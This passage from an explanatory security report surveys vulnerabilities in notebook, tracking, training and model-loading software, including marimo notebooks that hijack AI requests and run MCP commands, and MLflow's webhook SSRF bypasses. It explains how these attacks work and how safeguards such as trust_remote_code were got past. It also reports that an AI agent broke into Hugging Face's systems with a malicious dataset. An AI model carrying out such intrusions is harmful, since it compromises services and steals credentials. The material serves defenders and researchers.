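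The image and settings fixes look narrower. Kandhare reports that the image viewer now handles SVG files separately from other images, but this doesn't protect any other part of JupyterLab that might open an SVG. The developers sensibly advise administrators to treat a settings file, even after the patch, as something that can change how JupyterLab behaves. This suggests they don't think correcting two margins made all settings files safe.

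JupyterLab's controls on extensions also needed more than one repair. Administrators can restrict which extensions people install by listing the permitted ones or blocking particular names. Version 4.5.7 fixed CVE-2026-42266, in which JupyterLab didn't properly enforce the list of permitted extensions. A company couldn't solve this by using a PyPI proxy that offered only approved packages, according to GCVE's *GHSA-37w4-hwhx-4rc4* (2026). In August, OSV's *JupyterLab* (2026) listed a way around the block on particular names. PyPI treats some different spellings of a name as the same package, but JupyterLab didn't, so a user could install a blocked extension by typing its name differently.

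Most of these changes each corrected how JupyterLab handled untrusted content in one place, sometimes to guard against attacks nobody had yet tried. But the notebook page still displays such content under the same origin as the controls for running code, so another missing check could have the same result.

### Settings inside a marimo notebook

In marimo, the newer notebook program, two flaws published in August 2026 came from settings stored in the notebook file. A marimo notebook is a Python file, and since marimo 0.11.5 authors have been able to include settings in a block of comments. The format follows PEP 723, a Python standard for storing information about a script inside the script. The examples in the marimo release notes are harmless, such as choosing a dark theme. According to the notes, a notebook's settings override those of the project and the user.

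In CVE-2026-67618, an attacker could write a notebook that changed where marimo sends AI requests. If the victim opened the notebook and used an AI feature, marimo sent the request to the attacker, along with the victim's OpenAI key. The attacker could then use the key to run up charges on the victim's account. VulnCheck's *marimo API Key Exfiltration via Malicious Notebook PEP-723 Metadata* gives the flaw a score of 7.1.

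CVE-2026-75149 was more serious because the victim only had to open the notebook for editing. It involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI assistants to other programs. An MCP entry in marimo's settings can name a command that starts such a program. According to MITRE's *marimo < 0.23.15 Code Injection via MCP Server Configuration* (2026), marimo took this command from the notebook and ran it before executing any cell. The attacker didn't need a browser script or a button click, so this isn't XSS.

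*Marimo notebook flaw could run MCP commands before cells execute*, from GajShield, another security vendor, points out that opening the file in marimo just to inspect its cells could start the attacker's program. The usual advice to read a stranger's notebook before running it would therefore not have prevented the attack. Reading the file in an ordinary text editor would have been safe and would have shown the settings.

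The official record for the MCP flaw links to marimo's release notes and the code change, but not to an advisory by marimo. The detailed advisory it cites is by VulnCheck, the security company that assigned the CVE. Marimo has published its own warnings about other flaws, including a *Security Announcement* about a terminal that outsiders could open without logging in. People who relied on marimo's advisories could have missed the August flaws.

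The same change in version 0.23.15 fixes both August flaws. The program already tried to remove dangerous settings from notebooks, but an error in the code let some through. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-75149* reports that the developers corrected the error and added a list of the groups of settings a notebook may contain. Notebook authors should therefore be unable to use new groups until a developer adds them to the list. This is the clearest case in either program of a fix that removes a whole class of flaws, although a developer could still permit a group that contains a dangerous setting.

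The list can't protect against mistakes elsewhere in marimo. GitLab's *marimo contains a reflected cross-site scripting vulnerability in the notebook page* (June 2026) recorded a flaw in how the notebook page handled a file name in its web address. An attacker could put a script in a link, and the script would run under the marimo server's origin when a victim followed the link.

### Ten years of security fixes in Jupyter

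These individual cases don't show which kinds of flaw are most common in notebook software. In *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from commits, the recorded changes to a program's code. They collected all 156 open-source repositories from three GitHub organisations that develop JupyterLab, the Jupyter server and JupyterHub, a program that gives each member of a group a separate notebook server. The repositories' main branches contained 40,962 commits.

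The researchers reduced these to 62 security commits in several steps:

1. They searched the commit messages for patterns of words associated with security and discarded messages longer than 1,000 characters, which they took to come from automated tools. This left 400 commits.
2. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to match each message to one of the 25 entries in a 2024 list of dangerous software weaknesses. It matched 323.
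3. They checked the matches by hand and found that one repository had contributed only the results of automatic vulnerability scans. Removing these left 66 commits.
4. They reviewed the remaining labels by hand and kept 62 commits, which they grouped into broader categories.

The largest group, with 19 commits, concerned failures of protection mechanisms. Fourteen of these dealt with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. On a notebook server, such a request could try to change a file. Another 17 commits concerned access control. In one, developers of nbgitpuller, a tool that copies files from Git into a user's notebook server, added missing login checks.

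Only four commits concerned improper neutralisation, the category that includes XSS. Twelve dealt with the handling of resources such as files and memory, eight with poor coding practice, one with the order in which code runs and one with error handling.

This looks very different from the JupyterLab flaws of 2026, where the main problem is untrusted content in the page. One reason is that Jiang and colleagues also studied server programs, where request forgery and missing login checks are more likely. They counted commits rather than flaws, so if developers needed several attempts to get one protection right, each attempt could add to the total. The 14 request-forgery commits may therefore represent fewer than 14 vulnerabilities.

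The researchers also collected 60 CVEs from 2015 to 2024 for software in the Jupyter ecosystem. Most of those rated high or critical were web or access-control flaws, which broadly supports the results from the commits. Many came from servers and plugins outside the 156 repositories. The number of reports mentioning Jupyter notebooks in the NVD doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this could reflect closer scrutiny as well as more flaws.

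Jiang and colleagues found commits that loosened security by relaxing rules or silencing warnings, so that people working alone could set up Jupyter more easily. A 2017 change to JupyterHub, for example, suppressed warnings about missing encryption on single-user servers. The researchers advise against such settings on public servers. This change may have been reasonable, because JupyterHub normally puts a proxy in front of these servers and the proxy can handle the encryption, but the warning would matter on a server that people connect to directly.

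The study found no security issues in notebook documents themselves. This is weak evidence that notebooks from strangers are safe, because it examined ordinary bugs in popular projects, where an attacker's notebook would be unlikely to appear.

### What a search of commit messages misses

A search of this kind finds a security fix only if the developer described it as one. Developers have good reasons not to, because commits in open-source projects are public and a clear description could help attackers before users have upgraded. They also may not realise that a bug affects security. A search for security terms would miss a commit message as vague as MLflow's release note on its dataset flaw.

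The 1,000-character limit, meant to exclude automated messages, may also have removed some of the best evidence, because a developer explaining a complicated security fix can easily write that much. Jiang and colleagues don't estimate how many real fixes they lost this way.

Matching messages to a list of 25 weaknesses creates another gap, because some flaws aren't on the list. JupyterLab's token theft, for example, is classified partly as an open redirect, which the 2024 list doesn't include. The language model might have matched such a fix to a related weakness or left it unmatched. The researchers checked the model's 323 matches by hand but don't report checking the 77 commits it rejected.

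Commits and flaws don't correspond one to one, so even a perfect search would not produce a count of flaws. GitLab's *JupyterLab* (2026) links the SVG flaw to two commits that also appear in the CVE record for the settings flaw, so one commit can contain fixes for two vulnerabilities. The settings flaw also has a third commit, probably because the developers had to fix several versions of JupyterLab. Searching only the main branch avoids counting most of these repeated fixes, but it can miss a fix made only in an older version.

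Finally, a flaw doesn't appear in this kind of data until someone fixes it. The button flaw affected Jupyter Notebook from version 7.0.0, released in 2023, so it was present during the period Jiang and colleagues studied, but their search could not have found it because it wasn't fixed until 2026.

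## Which flaws let an attacker into a training or tracking server directly?

Most attacks on a notebook page need a victim to open a file, click a button or run a recipe. Servers that train models and track experiments accept requests from other machines, so an attacker who can reach one over the network may not need a user to do anything. Sometimes the server doesn't require a password, so the attacker doesn't need a coding error either.

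### Platforms that run anyone's pipeline

Submitting a pipeline means giving a server code to run, so a platform with pipelines needs to restrict who can submit them. JFrog surveyed six popular open-source platforms in 2024 and found that many of those with pipelines had no login or relied on users to add an external one. In the default installations of Seldon Core, Metaflow and MLRun (another tool for automating training and deployment), anyone with network access could run code on the platform. The research led to more than 20 CVEs across several suppliers.

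The developers of such platforms expect users to run them on a completely trusted network or to put their own login in front of them. JFrog doubts that many users do either, since people tend to install a platform on the local network and assume that it controls access. JFrog gives no figures, but attackers' success against Ray, another platform without a login, suggests the company is right.

The survey describes the defaults of 2024. Any of the three projects may have changed them since, so a team installing one now should check its current documentation. "Network access" usually means access to a company's internal network, which outsiders don't have until they break into something else. Once inside, they can submit a pipeline without the stolen credential that IBM's testers needed.

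MLflow's tracking server doesn't ask for a login by default either, according to a 2026 MLflow advisory copied in Endor Labs' *MLflow*. Owners can turn on a built-in login, but Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-2635* reports that the login's configuration file came with a default username and password. An attacker who knew them could log in as the administrator and run code, presumably on any server whose owner hadn't changed them. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8.

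A login also has to cover every part of the server. MLflow's *CHANGELOG* (2026) lists two fixes for gaps in this coverage in version 3.10.0. One added missing authentication to some of the server's routes, the addresses where it accepts particular kinds of request. The other enforced permissions on certain requests for stored files. The entries don't explain what an attacker could have done. Such gaps are a natural risk when the login is optional, because a new feature works in a default installation even if its developer forgets to protect it.

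### How far the attacker gets from one container

Some platforms run users' code in containers, which should limit the damage. JFrog tested this on two model-serving platforms, KServe and Seldon Core, with a model file that ran code when loaded. An attacker could often do the same from an account with limited permissions, since uploading a new model almost always requires fewer permissions than changing an existing one.

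KServe isolated the malicious model well enough that the researchers couldn't reach other models or datasets from it. Seldon Core also used a container but put all the models in the same one, so code in the malicious model could copy the others to an outside server or alter them. If the bank from the earlier example served its models this way, someone with permission to upload a test model could change the fraud model to approve their own payments.

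KServe's isolation can also fail, because all the containers on a machine share its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. JFrog gives CVE-2022-0185 as an example. JFrog slightly overstates the risk by treating every kernel flaw that raises a program's privileges as a way out, since container settings can block some of them. To reach other models, an attacker on KServe needed an unpatched kernel as well as a malicious model, while on Seldon Core the malicious model was enough.

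### File paths that lead out of their folder

Tracking servers and registries supply files on request, and many flaws come from how they check the requested path. Normally a server should supply only the files in one folder. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a path can start in the permitted folder, leave it and end anywhere on the disk. A server that checks only the start of the path won't detect this.

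CVE-2023-1177, an early file-path flaw in MLflow, required no login, and JFrog cites it as an example of unauthenticated remote code execution. In general, an attacker can use a file-path flaw to run code by overwriting a file that the server will later run, or by reading a file that contains a password or key.

The second method worked in Weave, a Weights & Biases toolkit for tracking applications built on language models. The flaw, CVE-2024-7340, was one of 22 that JFrog had found in 15 machine-learning projects by November 2024. Weave refused a request unless the permitted folder was among the folders in the requested path. But it checked this without first working out where the two dots led, so it accepted a path that passed through the permitted folder and then left it.

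Weave's developers had a second protection, a library function that refuses to supply anything outside a given folder. But they set that folder to the root of the file system, which contains every file on the machine.

When Weave ran as part of the Weights & Biases server, the files that a user with few permissions could download included a database file containing users' API keys in readable form. The user could find an administrator's key there and take over the administrator's role. This worked only if an administrator had an active key, which seems likely on a server that people use every day. Weights & Biases fixed the flaw in Weave 0.50.8.

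MLflow was still fixing problems of this type three years after CVE-2023-1177. Version 3.9.0 added a security check before unpacking archive files, and version 3.10.0 improved the path checks for archives on Windows. According to the changelog, 3.10.0 also fixed a flaw that let attackers read arbitrary files by bypassing a check on the tags of stored prompts. Developers have to check paths correctly in every feature that handles files, and on every operating system they support.

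### Accounts with too much power

Most of the server flaws in JFrog's November study require some kind of account, so they are more useful to a junior employee, a contractor or someone with a stolen password than to a complete outsider.

ZenML Cloud, a paid service for running pipelines, had a flaw in how it assigned roles. Each customer has an organisation containing one or more servers. An attacker with view-only access to a victim's server could create a role in the attacker's own organisation and apply it to the victim's server. The service allowed this, apparently because it checked permissions for organisations and servers separately. The attacker could then take on the role and become an administrator of the victim's server, with access to its models and stored passwords. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly.

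The web interface of Mage AI, an open-source pipeline tool, includes a terminal that runs commands on the server. When a command arrived, the program checked the user's login token, marked the request as valid, and then looked up the user to see whether their role allowed terminal access. If the user's account had been deleted, there was no role to check, and the request stayed valid.

In Mage AI, deleting a user could give them more privileges than they had before (CVE-2024-45187). Mage AI kept tokens for 30 days by default, so a former employee who had never had terminal access could use an old token to run commands in the terminal with full control of the machine.

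JFrog also found three flaws that let users with Mage AI's "Viewer" role read text files anywhere on the server. JFrog says all the Mage AI flaws can lead to RCE, but the case for these three is much weaker, because the attacker would have to study the particular server and find something useful, such as an encrypted password they could crack and use to log in by another route.

Other flaws in the study came from programs that treated a user's text as instructions. Deep Lake, Activeloop's database for AI data, could import datasets from the public site Kaggle. It inserted the dataset's name into a command and passed the command to the operating system. Certain characters mark the start of a new command, so an attacker could use them to add their own command after the name. This command injection flaw, CVE-2024-6507, was dangerous mainly in applications that let outsiders choose which dataset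 to import. Deep Lake 3.9.11 includes the fix.

Vanna AI, a library that turns plain-language questions into database queries, had a similar flaw. To chart the results, it had a language model write Python code and then ran that code. JFrog found that a carefully worded question could make the model write harmful code instead (CVE-2024-5565). Anyone who could send questions to an application built this way could run code on its host.

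### MLflow's webhooks

A webhook is an address to which a program sends a message when something happens. For example, a team can have MLflow notify its deployment system whenever someone registers a new model version. According to MLflow's *Webhooks*, the feature is still experimental and works only when MLflow stores its records in an SQL database, as the default server does.

The feature makes a server send requests to an address that a user supplies. It originally had no restrictions, so an attacker could enter the address of an internal service, and MLflow would send its message there. OSV's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in mlflow/mlflow* (2026) records this SSRF flaw as CVE-2026-2393.

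The developers needed several attempts to stop this:

| MLflow version | How it checked the address | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first fix | It didn't | Any address |
| 3.10.0 | Looked up the webhook's host name and rejected internal addresses before sending | Redirects, and host names that changed address after the check |
| 3.15.0 | Checked the address of the machine it had actually connected to | Some internal addresses in IPv6 form |
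| 3.16.0 | Converted those addresses to their ordinary form before checking | No further bypass in MLflow's advisory |

OSV lists 3.9.0 as the version that fixed CVE-2026-2393, but this is probably wrong. MLflow released 3.9.0 on 28 January 2026, and its changelog for that version lists no webhook fix. Vulners' *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) dates the report of the flaw on huntr, a site that rewards people for finding vulnerabilities, to 10 February. The changelog for 3.10.0, released on 20 February, does list a fix for webhook addresses, which is probably the fix for CVE-2026-2393. If so, a company that relied on OSV's record and upgraded only to 3.9.0 still had no protection against the flaw.

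The severity score of 7.1 is also questionable, because it assumes that the attacker has an ordinary account. The score seems too low for a default MLflow server, which has no accounts, so anyone who could reach it could create a webhook. It seems too high for a server with logins, because only administrators can create or test webhooks there, according to MLflow's documentation.

### Two ways past the guard

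By default, the guard in 3.10.0 accepted only https URLs, and it rejected host names that resolved to private or local addresses. It repeated the check whenever MLflow sent a message, so it also covered webhooks created before the upgrade. According to the documentation, this kept webhooks from reaching internal services.

But the guard checked only the address that the user had entered. A website can respond to a request with a redirect, which tells the visitor to go to another address. An attacker could set up a public website and enter its address as a webhook, and the guard would approve it. When MLflow sent its message, the site would reply with a redirect to an internal address. MLflow would follow it without checking the new address or requiring it to begin with https.

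MLflow also looked up the host name twice in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates host names into numerical addresses. The first lookup was for the guard's check and the second was for the connection itself. An attacker who controlled the domain could supply a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second, a technique called DNS rebinding. Endor Labs' copy of the advisory describes redirects as the reliable method of the two. These weaknesses are tracked together as CVE-2026-64849.

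Version 3.15.0 fixed both by moving the check to after the connection is made. MLflow now connects, checks the IP address of the machine it reached, and disconnects before sending anything if that address is internal. A redirect requires a new connection, which goes through the same check. This is a much better fix than a rule against redirects because it works however the attacker got MLflow to the address.

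MLflow 3.15.0 could still miss some internal addresses. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, has several ways to include an older IPv4 address, and MLflow's check didn't decode all of them. Several people reported ways to exploit this, and the developers fixed four bypasses in 3.16.0. The advisory recommends that version for anyone on a network that uses IPv6 or translates between IPv6 and IPv4.

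### Why the reply exposed cloud credentials

With many SSRF flaws, an attacker can make a server send a request but can't see the reply. That can still do damage, but it's a poor way to steal information. In MLflow, the attacker could see the reply. MLflow can send a sample message to test a webhook, and it included the text of the reply in the test result. If the attacker had redirected the message to an internal service, MLflow returned that service's reply.

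On a rented cloud machine, the internal service most valuable to an attacker is usually the metadata service, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for other parts of the company's cloud account without requiring a password. The attacker in the Capital One breach also used the metadata service. A tracking server often needs to read and write models in cloud storage, so its credentials are likely to give access to that storage. An attacker who obtained them could use them from another computer until they expired.

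The redirect also let an attacker choose the type of request MLflow sent. A webhook message is a POST request, which delivers data, while programs normally read from a web service with a GET request. A redirect with the common code 302 made MLflow switch from POST to GET, while codes 307 and 308 kept the POST request and its contents. According to the advisory, an attacker could use 307 and 308 redirects to send commands to internal services, such as a command to shut down an application.

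The person who reported the flaw tested it on MLflow 3.13.0 with default settings. They had no cloud machine, so they put a made-up secret on a local service and retrieved it, which confirmed that an outsider could read replies from internal services. Whether the same request would return real credentials depends on the cloud provider. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services require a special header in each request, and the newer version of Amazon's requires a token that the program must obtain first. A redirect alone can't supply the header or the token, so the danger was probably greatest on Amazon machines that still allowed the older version.

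### What attackers did with the flaw

CVE-2026-64849 was public well before it had a CVE number. One researcher reported it to MLflow privately on 12 June 2026, and another found it independently and described it publicly on MLflow's GitHub page on 26 June, but Cyber Daily dates the disclosure to 2 August. The CVE record, MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), appeared on 17 August with a score of 9.3. Two days later, the US agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Federal agencies had until 2 September to fix it.

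The security firm watchTowr, which sells a service for finding exposed systems, said that attackers began exploiting the flaw on cloud-hosted servers within hours of the CVE's publication. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, by Arghire, quotes the firm's warning that attackers were using the flaw to "exfiltrate cloud credentials and secrets". The timing is plausible, but anyone who read the GitHub post could have started seven weeks earlier. August may be when watchTowr began to look, or when enough attackers had noticed the flaw for their activity to be easy to spot.

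There is good evidence that attackers tried to use this flaw. In addition to watchTowr's statement, CISA's entry in the CVE record marks exploitation as "active". The entry also lists the attack as automatable, unlike the one on MLflow's dataset tables, because a program could send the same few requests to thousands of servers without knowing anything about their owners.

The evidence that anyone lost credentials is weaker. The watchTowr statement doesn't identify a victim or say how many servers the attackers got into. Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* reports that decoy servers recorded attempts to reach the metadata services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also refers to "several confirmed incidents" in which attackers stole credentials and used them to mine cryptocurrency or create new accounts. The decoy records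 show only attempts, and those aimed at Google and Microsoft would probably have failed on a real machine too if the attackers used only the redirect method. The incidents would prove theft, but the only evidence for them is a security vendor's claim. Theft probably did occur, given how easy the attack was, but a log from a real victim would be much stronger evidence.

Early accounts also overstated the flaw's scope. The original CVE record covered every version of MLflow before 3.15.0 and described the vulnerable function as "unauthenticated". By November, according to OpenCVE's *MLflow* (2026), the revised record covered only versions from 3.3.0 onwards and specified that the attack works without a password only if the server has no login. On a server with MLflow's own login, the attacker would have needed an administrator's account or a default password that the owner had never changed.

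## When is loading a model or dataset a security flaw?

The attack on MLflow's webhooks depended on a mistake in how MLflow checked addresses, but a malicious model can run an attacker's code even if every program that handles it works as intended. People therefore disagree about whether this is a security flaw and, if so, whose. Developers are most willing to call it a flaw when a library is advertised as blocking such code but doesn't.

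### Model files that contain code

A pickle file can include instructions to call functions. An object's `__reduce__` method tells pickle what to call when it rebuilds the object, and an attacker can use this method to make pickle run system commands.

PyTorch, a popular library for building models, saves them with pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a PyTorch model with extra code at the front of the file. When a developer loads the model, the code deletes the files on their machine.

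Avoiding pickle files isn't enough, because most model formats in use can run code on loading, according to JFrog. Keras, a library for building neural networks out of layers, lets developers write their own Python in a Lambda layer. The older Keras format, H5, stores that Python as a compiled code object inside the model file. JFrog made an H5 model that opened the calculator program when loaded. Keras also uses H5 files to store weights alone, without layer code, so users can't tell from the file extension whether loading a file could run code.

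Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores only the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights. Each file starts with a plain list of the arrays' names, sizes and number types, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to make the loader call a function. PyTorch's weights_only setting is meant to achieve a similar result with pickle files by accepting only arrays and simple values.

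But to run a model, a program needs both the weights and code that defines the layers and how they connect. For common designs, the user's library already includes this code, but for a new design the user may have to get it from the model's author. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that in that case, storing the weights separately only moves the danger to the author's code.

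The ONNX format stores the whole model, but only as a combination of operations from a fixed list. The safetensors study counts ONNX among the formats in which attackers can hide code, while Digregorio and colleagues consider this unlikely because the list is limited. Their view is more convincing for ordinary ONNX files, though they note that external libraries can add operations to the list.

Pickle is still common despite these alternatives. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face used it. Restrictive loading settings would reject 15% of those models, so a library that refused all unusual pickle files would break many models already in use.

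### The user's fault or the library's?

The argument for blaming the user is that the danger is well known. JFrog gives the same reason for saying that a library shouldn't get a CVE just for loading pickle files. The argument is much weaker when a library offers a setting that is supposed to make loading safe.

Keras has such a setting, safe_mode, which is on by default and blocks the code in Lambda layers. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, a Hugging Face format for scikit-learn models. Both describe a model's structure in JSON, which many people regard as harmless because it is only text. The researchers found six flaws, each of which let a malicious model run code.

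In the first Keras flaw, CVE-2025-1550, the JSON could name an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer. Keras would then call the function, even one that ran system commands. To fix this, the developers limited the names to those from a short list of trusted modules, mostly parts of Keras. The researchers got around the limit by using functions within Keras, including one that turned safe mode off while the model was loading.

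The third Keras flaw led to an open disagreement about responsibility. If a user loaded an H5 file with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning. Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, marked the problem as infeasible to fix. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", and that loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. It added that the Keras developers might disagree, and they did, extending safe mode to H5 files in version 3.11.3. Google, as the CNA, then assigned the flaw a CVE.

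Google's general point is reasonable. If a file can describe almost any Python object, a library has to anticipate every harmful combination, and the second Keras flaw shows how hard that is. But this doesn't justify silently ignoring the safe mode setting. Keras could at least have refused to load the file or told the user that the setting had no effect.

Users do rely on such names. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would feel running several short loading scripts. The average comfort rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with Keras's safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number of people worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The difference is large, though the sample was small and recruited partly through social media.

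Several weeks after two of the Skops flaws became public, the researchers uploaded files to Hugging Face that exploited them. The site labelled both files "Safe", but none of its scanners supported the Skops format, so the label meant only that they had found nothing.

*PickleBall* offers some evidence that libraries could do more than warn people. It presents a tool that analyzes a library's source code to work out what a normal model needs to do while loading, then blocks everything else. The tool rejected every malicious model in the paper's dataset and correctly loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. JFrog's argument that nobody can make pickle safe without making it less useful is therefore only partly right, though failing to load a fifth of harmless models is a serious drawback.

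Leaving the decision to users works only if they check what they load. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%), in more than 5,000 projects altogether. In a closer study of Python files from 817 projects, they found no recurring code that checked where a model had come from or whether its contents were safe.

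These figures show how rarely developers check, but they don't measure how many projects are in danger. A scanner may flag a file only because it can run code. Digregorio and colleagues found that Protect AI's scanner marked a Lambda layer as suspicious even though it did nothing. A project that names a flagged model may also be loading a safe version of its weights instead, if the model's author supplies one.

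### How Hugging Face Datasets changed its default

Loading a dataset can also run code, although JFrog found this much rarer. Its one example was Hugging Face Datasets, a library that downloads and opens datasets. If a dataset's repository contained a Python script with the same name as the repository, the library ran the script by default.

Dataset authors used these scripts to prepare their data. JFrog gives the example of a harmless collection of exam questions, whose repository held a data file and a matching script. A data scientist could easily load the dataset without knowing that the script existed, and an attacker could publish a similar dataset with a malicious script.

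JFrog classed this as an inherent flaw. In version 2.20.0, released around June 2024, Hugging Face changed the default so that scripts ran only if the user set an option. According to JFrog, the maintainers had come to see automatic execution as a major problem.

The maintainers changed their minds about how much a user agrees to by requesting a dataset, though the scripts were no more dangerous in June than in May. JFrog describes inherent flaws as having no patches, but in this case a new default provided much of the protection that a patch would have. A company that watched only for CVEs might still have missed the reason to upgrade.

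An option that asks for the user's consent doesn't protect a service that opens strangers' files automatically. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems with a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads through two routes, a loader that accepted remote code and a template-injection flaw similar to the one in MLflow's recipe settings.

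The agent also got information from the server without running any code. HDF5, the general data format behind Keras's H5 files, lets a dataset refer to data in another file. Heber (2026), the head of the organisation that maintains HDF5, explains that the agent uploaded valid files that referred to files on Hugging Face's server. The service read the server's files and returned their contents, including its own environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys.

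Heber says HDF5 behaved as documented, and Hugging Face fixed the problem in its own software. Heber still wants HDF5 to have a mode for untrusted files that blocks outside references by default. This would be much the same change that Hugging Face made to Datasets, and for a similar reason, since the original design assumed that people would open only files from sources they trusted.

### Custom code on five model-sharing platforms

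Some models come with Python files that run when the model is loaded, usually because its design is too new for standard libraries to include. A user normally has to allow this by turning on an option such as trust_remote_code. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common such code is on five platforms and what automated tools find in it.

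The researchers put the total at about 45,000 repositories, although their figures for the individual platforms add up to 46,097. Hugging Face had by far the most, but these made up only 1.74% of its 2.1 million repositories. The researchers then ran three static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep | Flagged by CodeQL |
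|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | None |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.0% | 12.5% | None |

The number of repositories that need custom code is probably lower than the figure in the first column. Siddiq and colleagues included any repository with certain file names, such as `__init__.py`, which is common in all kinds of Python projects. They partly corrected for this by tracing which files could run during loading, which reduced the set from 128,487 Python files to 67,009. The analysers' results cover only this smaller set.

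The three tools produce such different results because they look for different things. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's warnings were about assert statements, which programmers use to check their assumptions and are rarely dangerous. On each of the three platforms where CodeQL found anything, more than 95% of its warnings concerned a possible timing attack, in which an attacker guesses a secret from how long a program takes to compare it with something else. Most model-loading code has no obvious secret to compare. One likely explanation is that these tools look for variable names containing words such as "token", which usually means a password-like credential but in a language model means a piece of text. The same confusion could account for many of Bandit's 10,097 warnings about hard-coded passwords.

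Semgrep's results are more relevant because unsafe deserialization was its most common finding on every platform, and it also often found code that executes text as a program. But a call to pickle in a model's code is dangerous only if an attacker can change the file it loads, and static analysis usually can't determine whether an attacker can do so.

Siddiq and colleagues also searched for signs of known malware with YARA, a tool that matches files against a list of patterns. It flagged 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The researchers don't regard the matches as clear evidence of malware.

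A warning from any of these tools therefore doesn't prove that an attacker can exploit the code or that its author meant harm, and a clean result doesn't prove that the code is safe. Malicious loading code can work without a programming mistake, because the user has already agreed to run it, and a short program that sends a file to a website can look normal. The study is better evidence of how much strangers' code people may run than of how much of that code is malicious.

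The platforms did little to contain such code. As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic scanning, and none of the five fully isolated custom code while a model loaded. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution, which is practical for its 16 repositories but would not be for a platform with two million.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 discussions among developers, mostly issues and proposed code changes on GitHub. Many users thought that turning on trust_remote_code only let the library read a model's descriptive information. Others confused it with choosing a particular version of a model. Some developers refused to turn it on and edited the model's files by hand instead. We can't tell from these posts how common each mistake is, since people tend to post when something has gone wrong, but they weaken the argument that a user who turned on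 the option must have accepted the risk.

### CVE-2026-4372: code that ran with the option off

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, has an option called trust_remote_code. When the option is off, which is the default, Transformers is supposed to build a model using only its own code. *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*, an advisory from Pluto Security, describes a flaw the firm found through which a user who left the option off could still have run an attacker's code.

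The attack started in config.json, a text file that describes a model's design. The Transformers library copied every field in this file into its own settings, including fields that only the library was meant to set. One of these internal fields selected the code for attention, the calculation a language model uses to relate parts of a text to each other.

Transformers could download faster versions of that code, called kernels, from Hugging Face. These are unrelated to notebook kernels. If the internal field contained an account and repository name, Transformers treated it as the location of a kernel. It downloaded the Python package from there and imported it, which ran the attacker's code. The model then loaded normally, so the victim saw nothing wrong.

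The trust_remote_code option didn't prevent this because it covered custom model code, while kernels used a separate loading path that never checked it. The developers had anticipated part of the problem, so Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration and ignored the public version when it read one. But it didn't remove the internal field when it read a configuration, which left users exposed to files from strangers.

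Version 5.3.0 of Transformers, released on 4 March 2026, fixed the flaw by ignoring two internal fields in a downloaded configuration and requiring trust_remote_code for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto criticises the first change because it blocks only fields already known to be dangerous. The second is more robust because it applies no matter how an attacker gets a kernel's name into the library.

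Pluto counts 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. This greatly overstates the number of people at risk, because the attack worked only if the victim had also installed an optional package, kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto argues that this requirement concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because companies with powerful graphics chips were likely to have the package, but it probably did both. Neither figure is a count of users, because automated systems download the same package many times.

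Pluto reports that the flaw affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x. This range is more believable than the one in GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372*, which lists every version before 5.3.0, because Pluto traces the flaw to a specific code change that first appeared in 4.56.0. The firm demonstrated the attack itself and doesn't identify a real victim.

Hugging Face fixed the flaw nine days after Pluto reported it and disputed only the severity score, which it lowered from 9.6 to 7.8. No one involved seems to have blamed the user, although the victim had loaded a stranger's model, just like the victim of a malicious pickle file. The difference is that Transformers users had been told this kind of loading wouldn't run remote code.

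Similar safeguards have failed elsewhere. In 2025, a PyTorch flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a model run code even with weights_only turned on. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another way past trust_remote_code, in the Transformers code that loads LightGlue models, where a value in the model's own configuration overrode the user's choice. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three more CVEs in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images.

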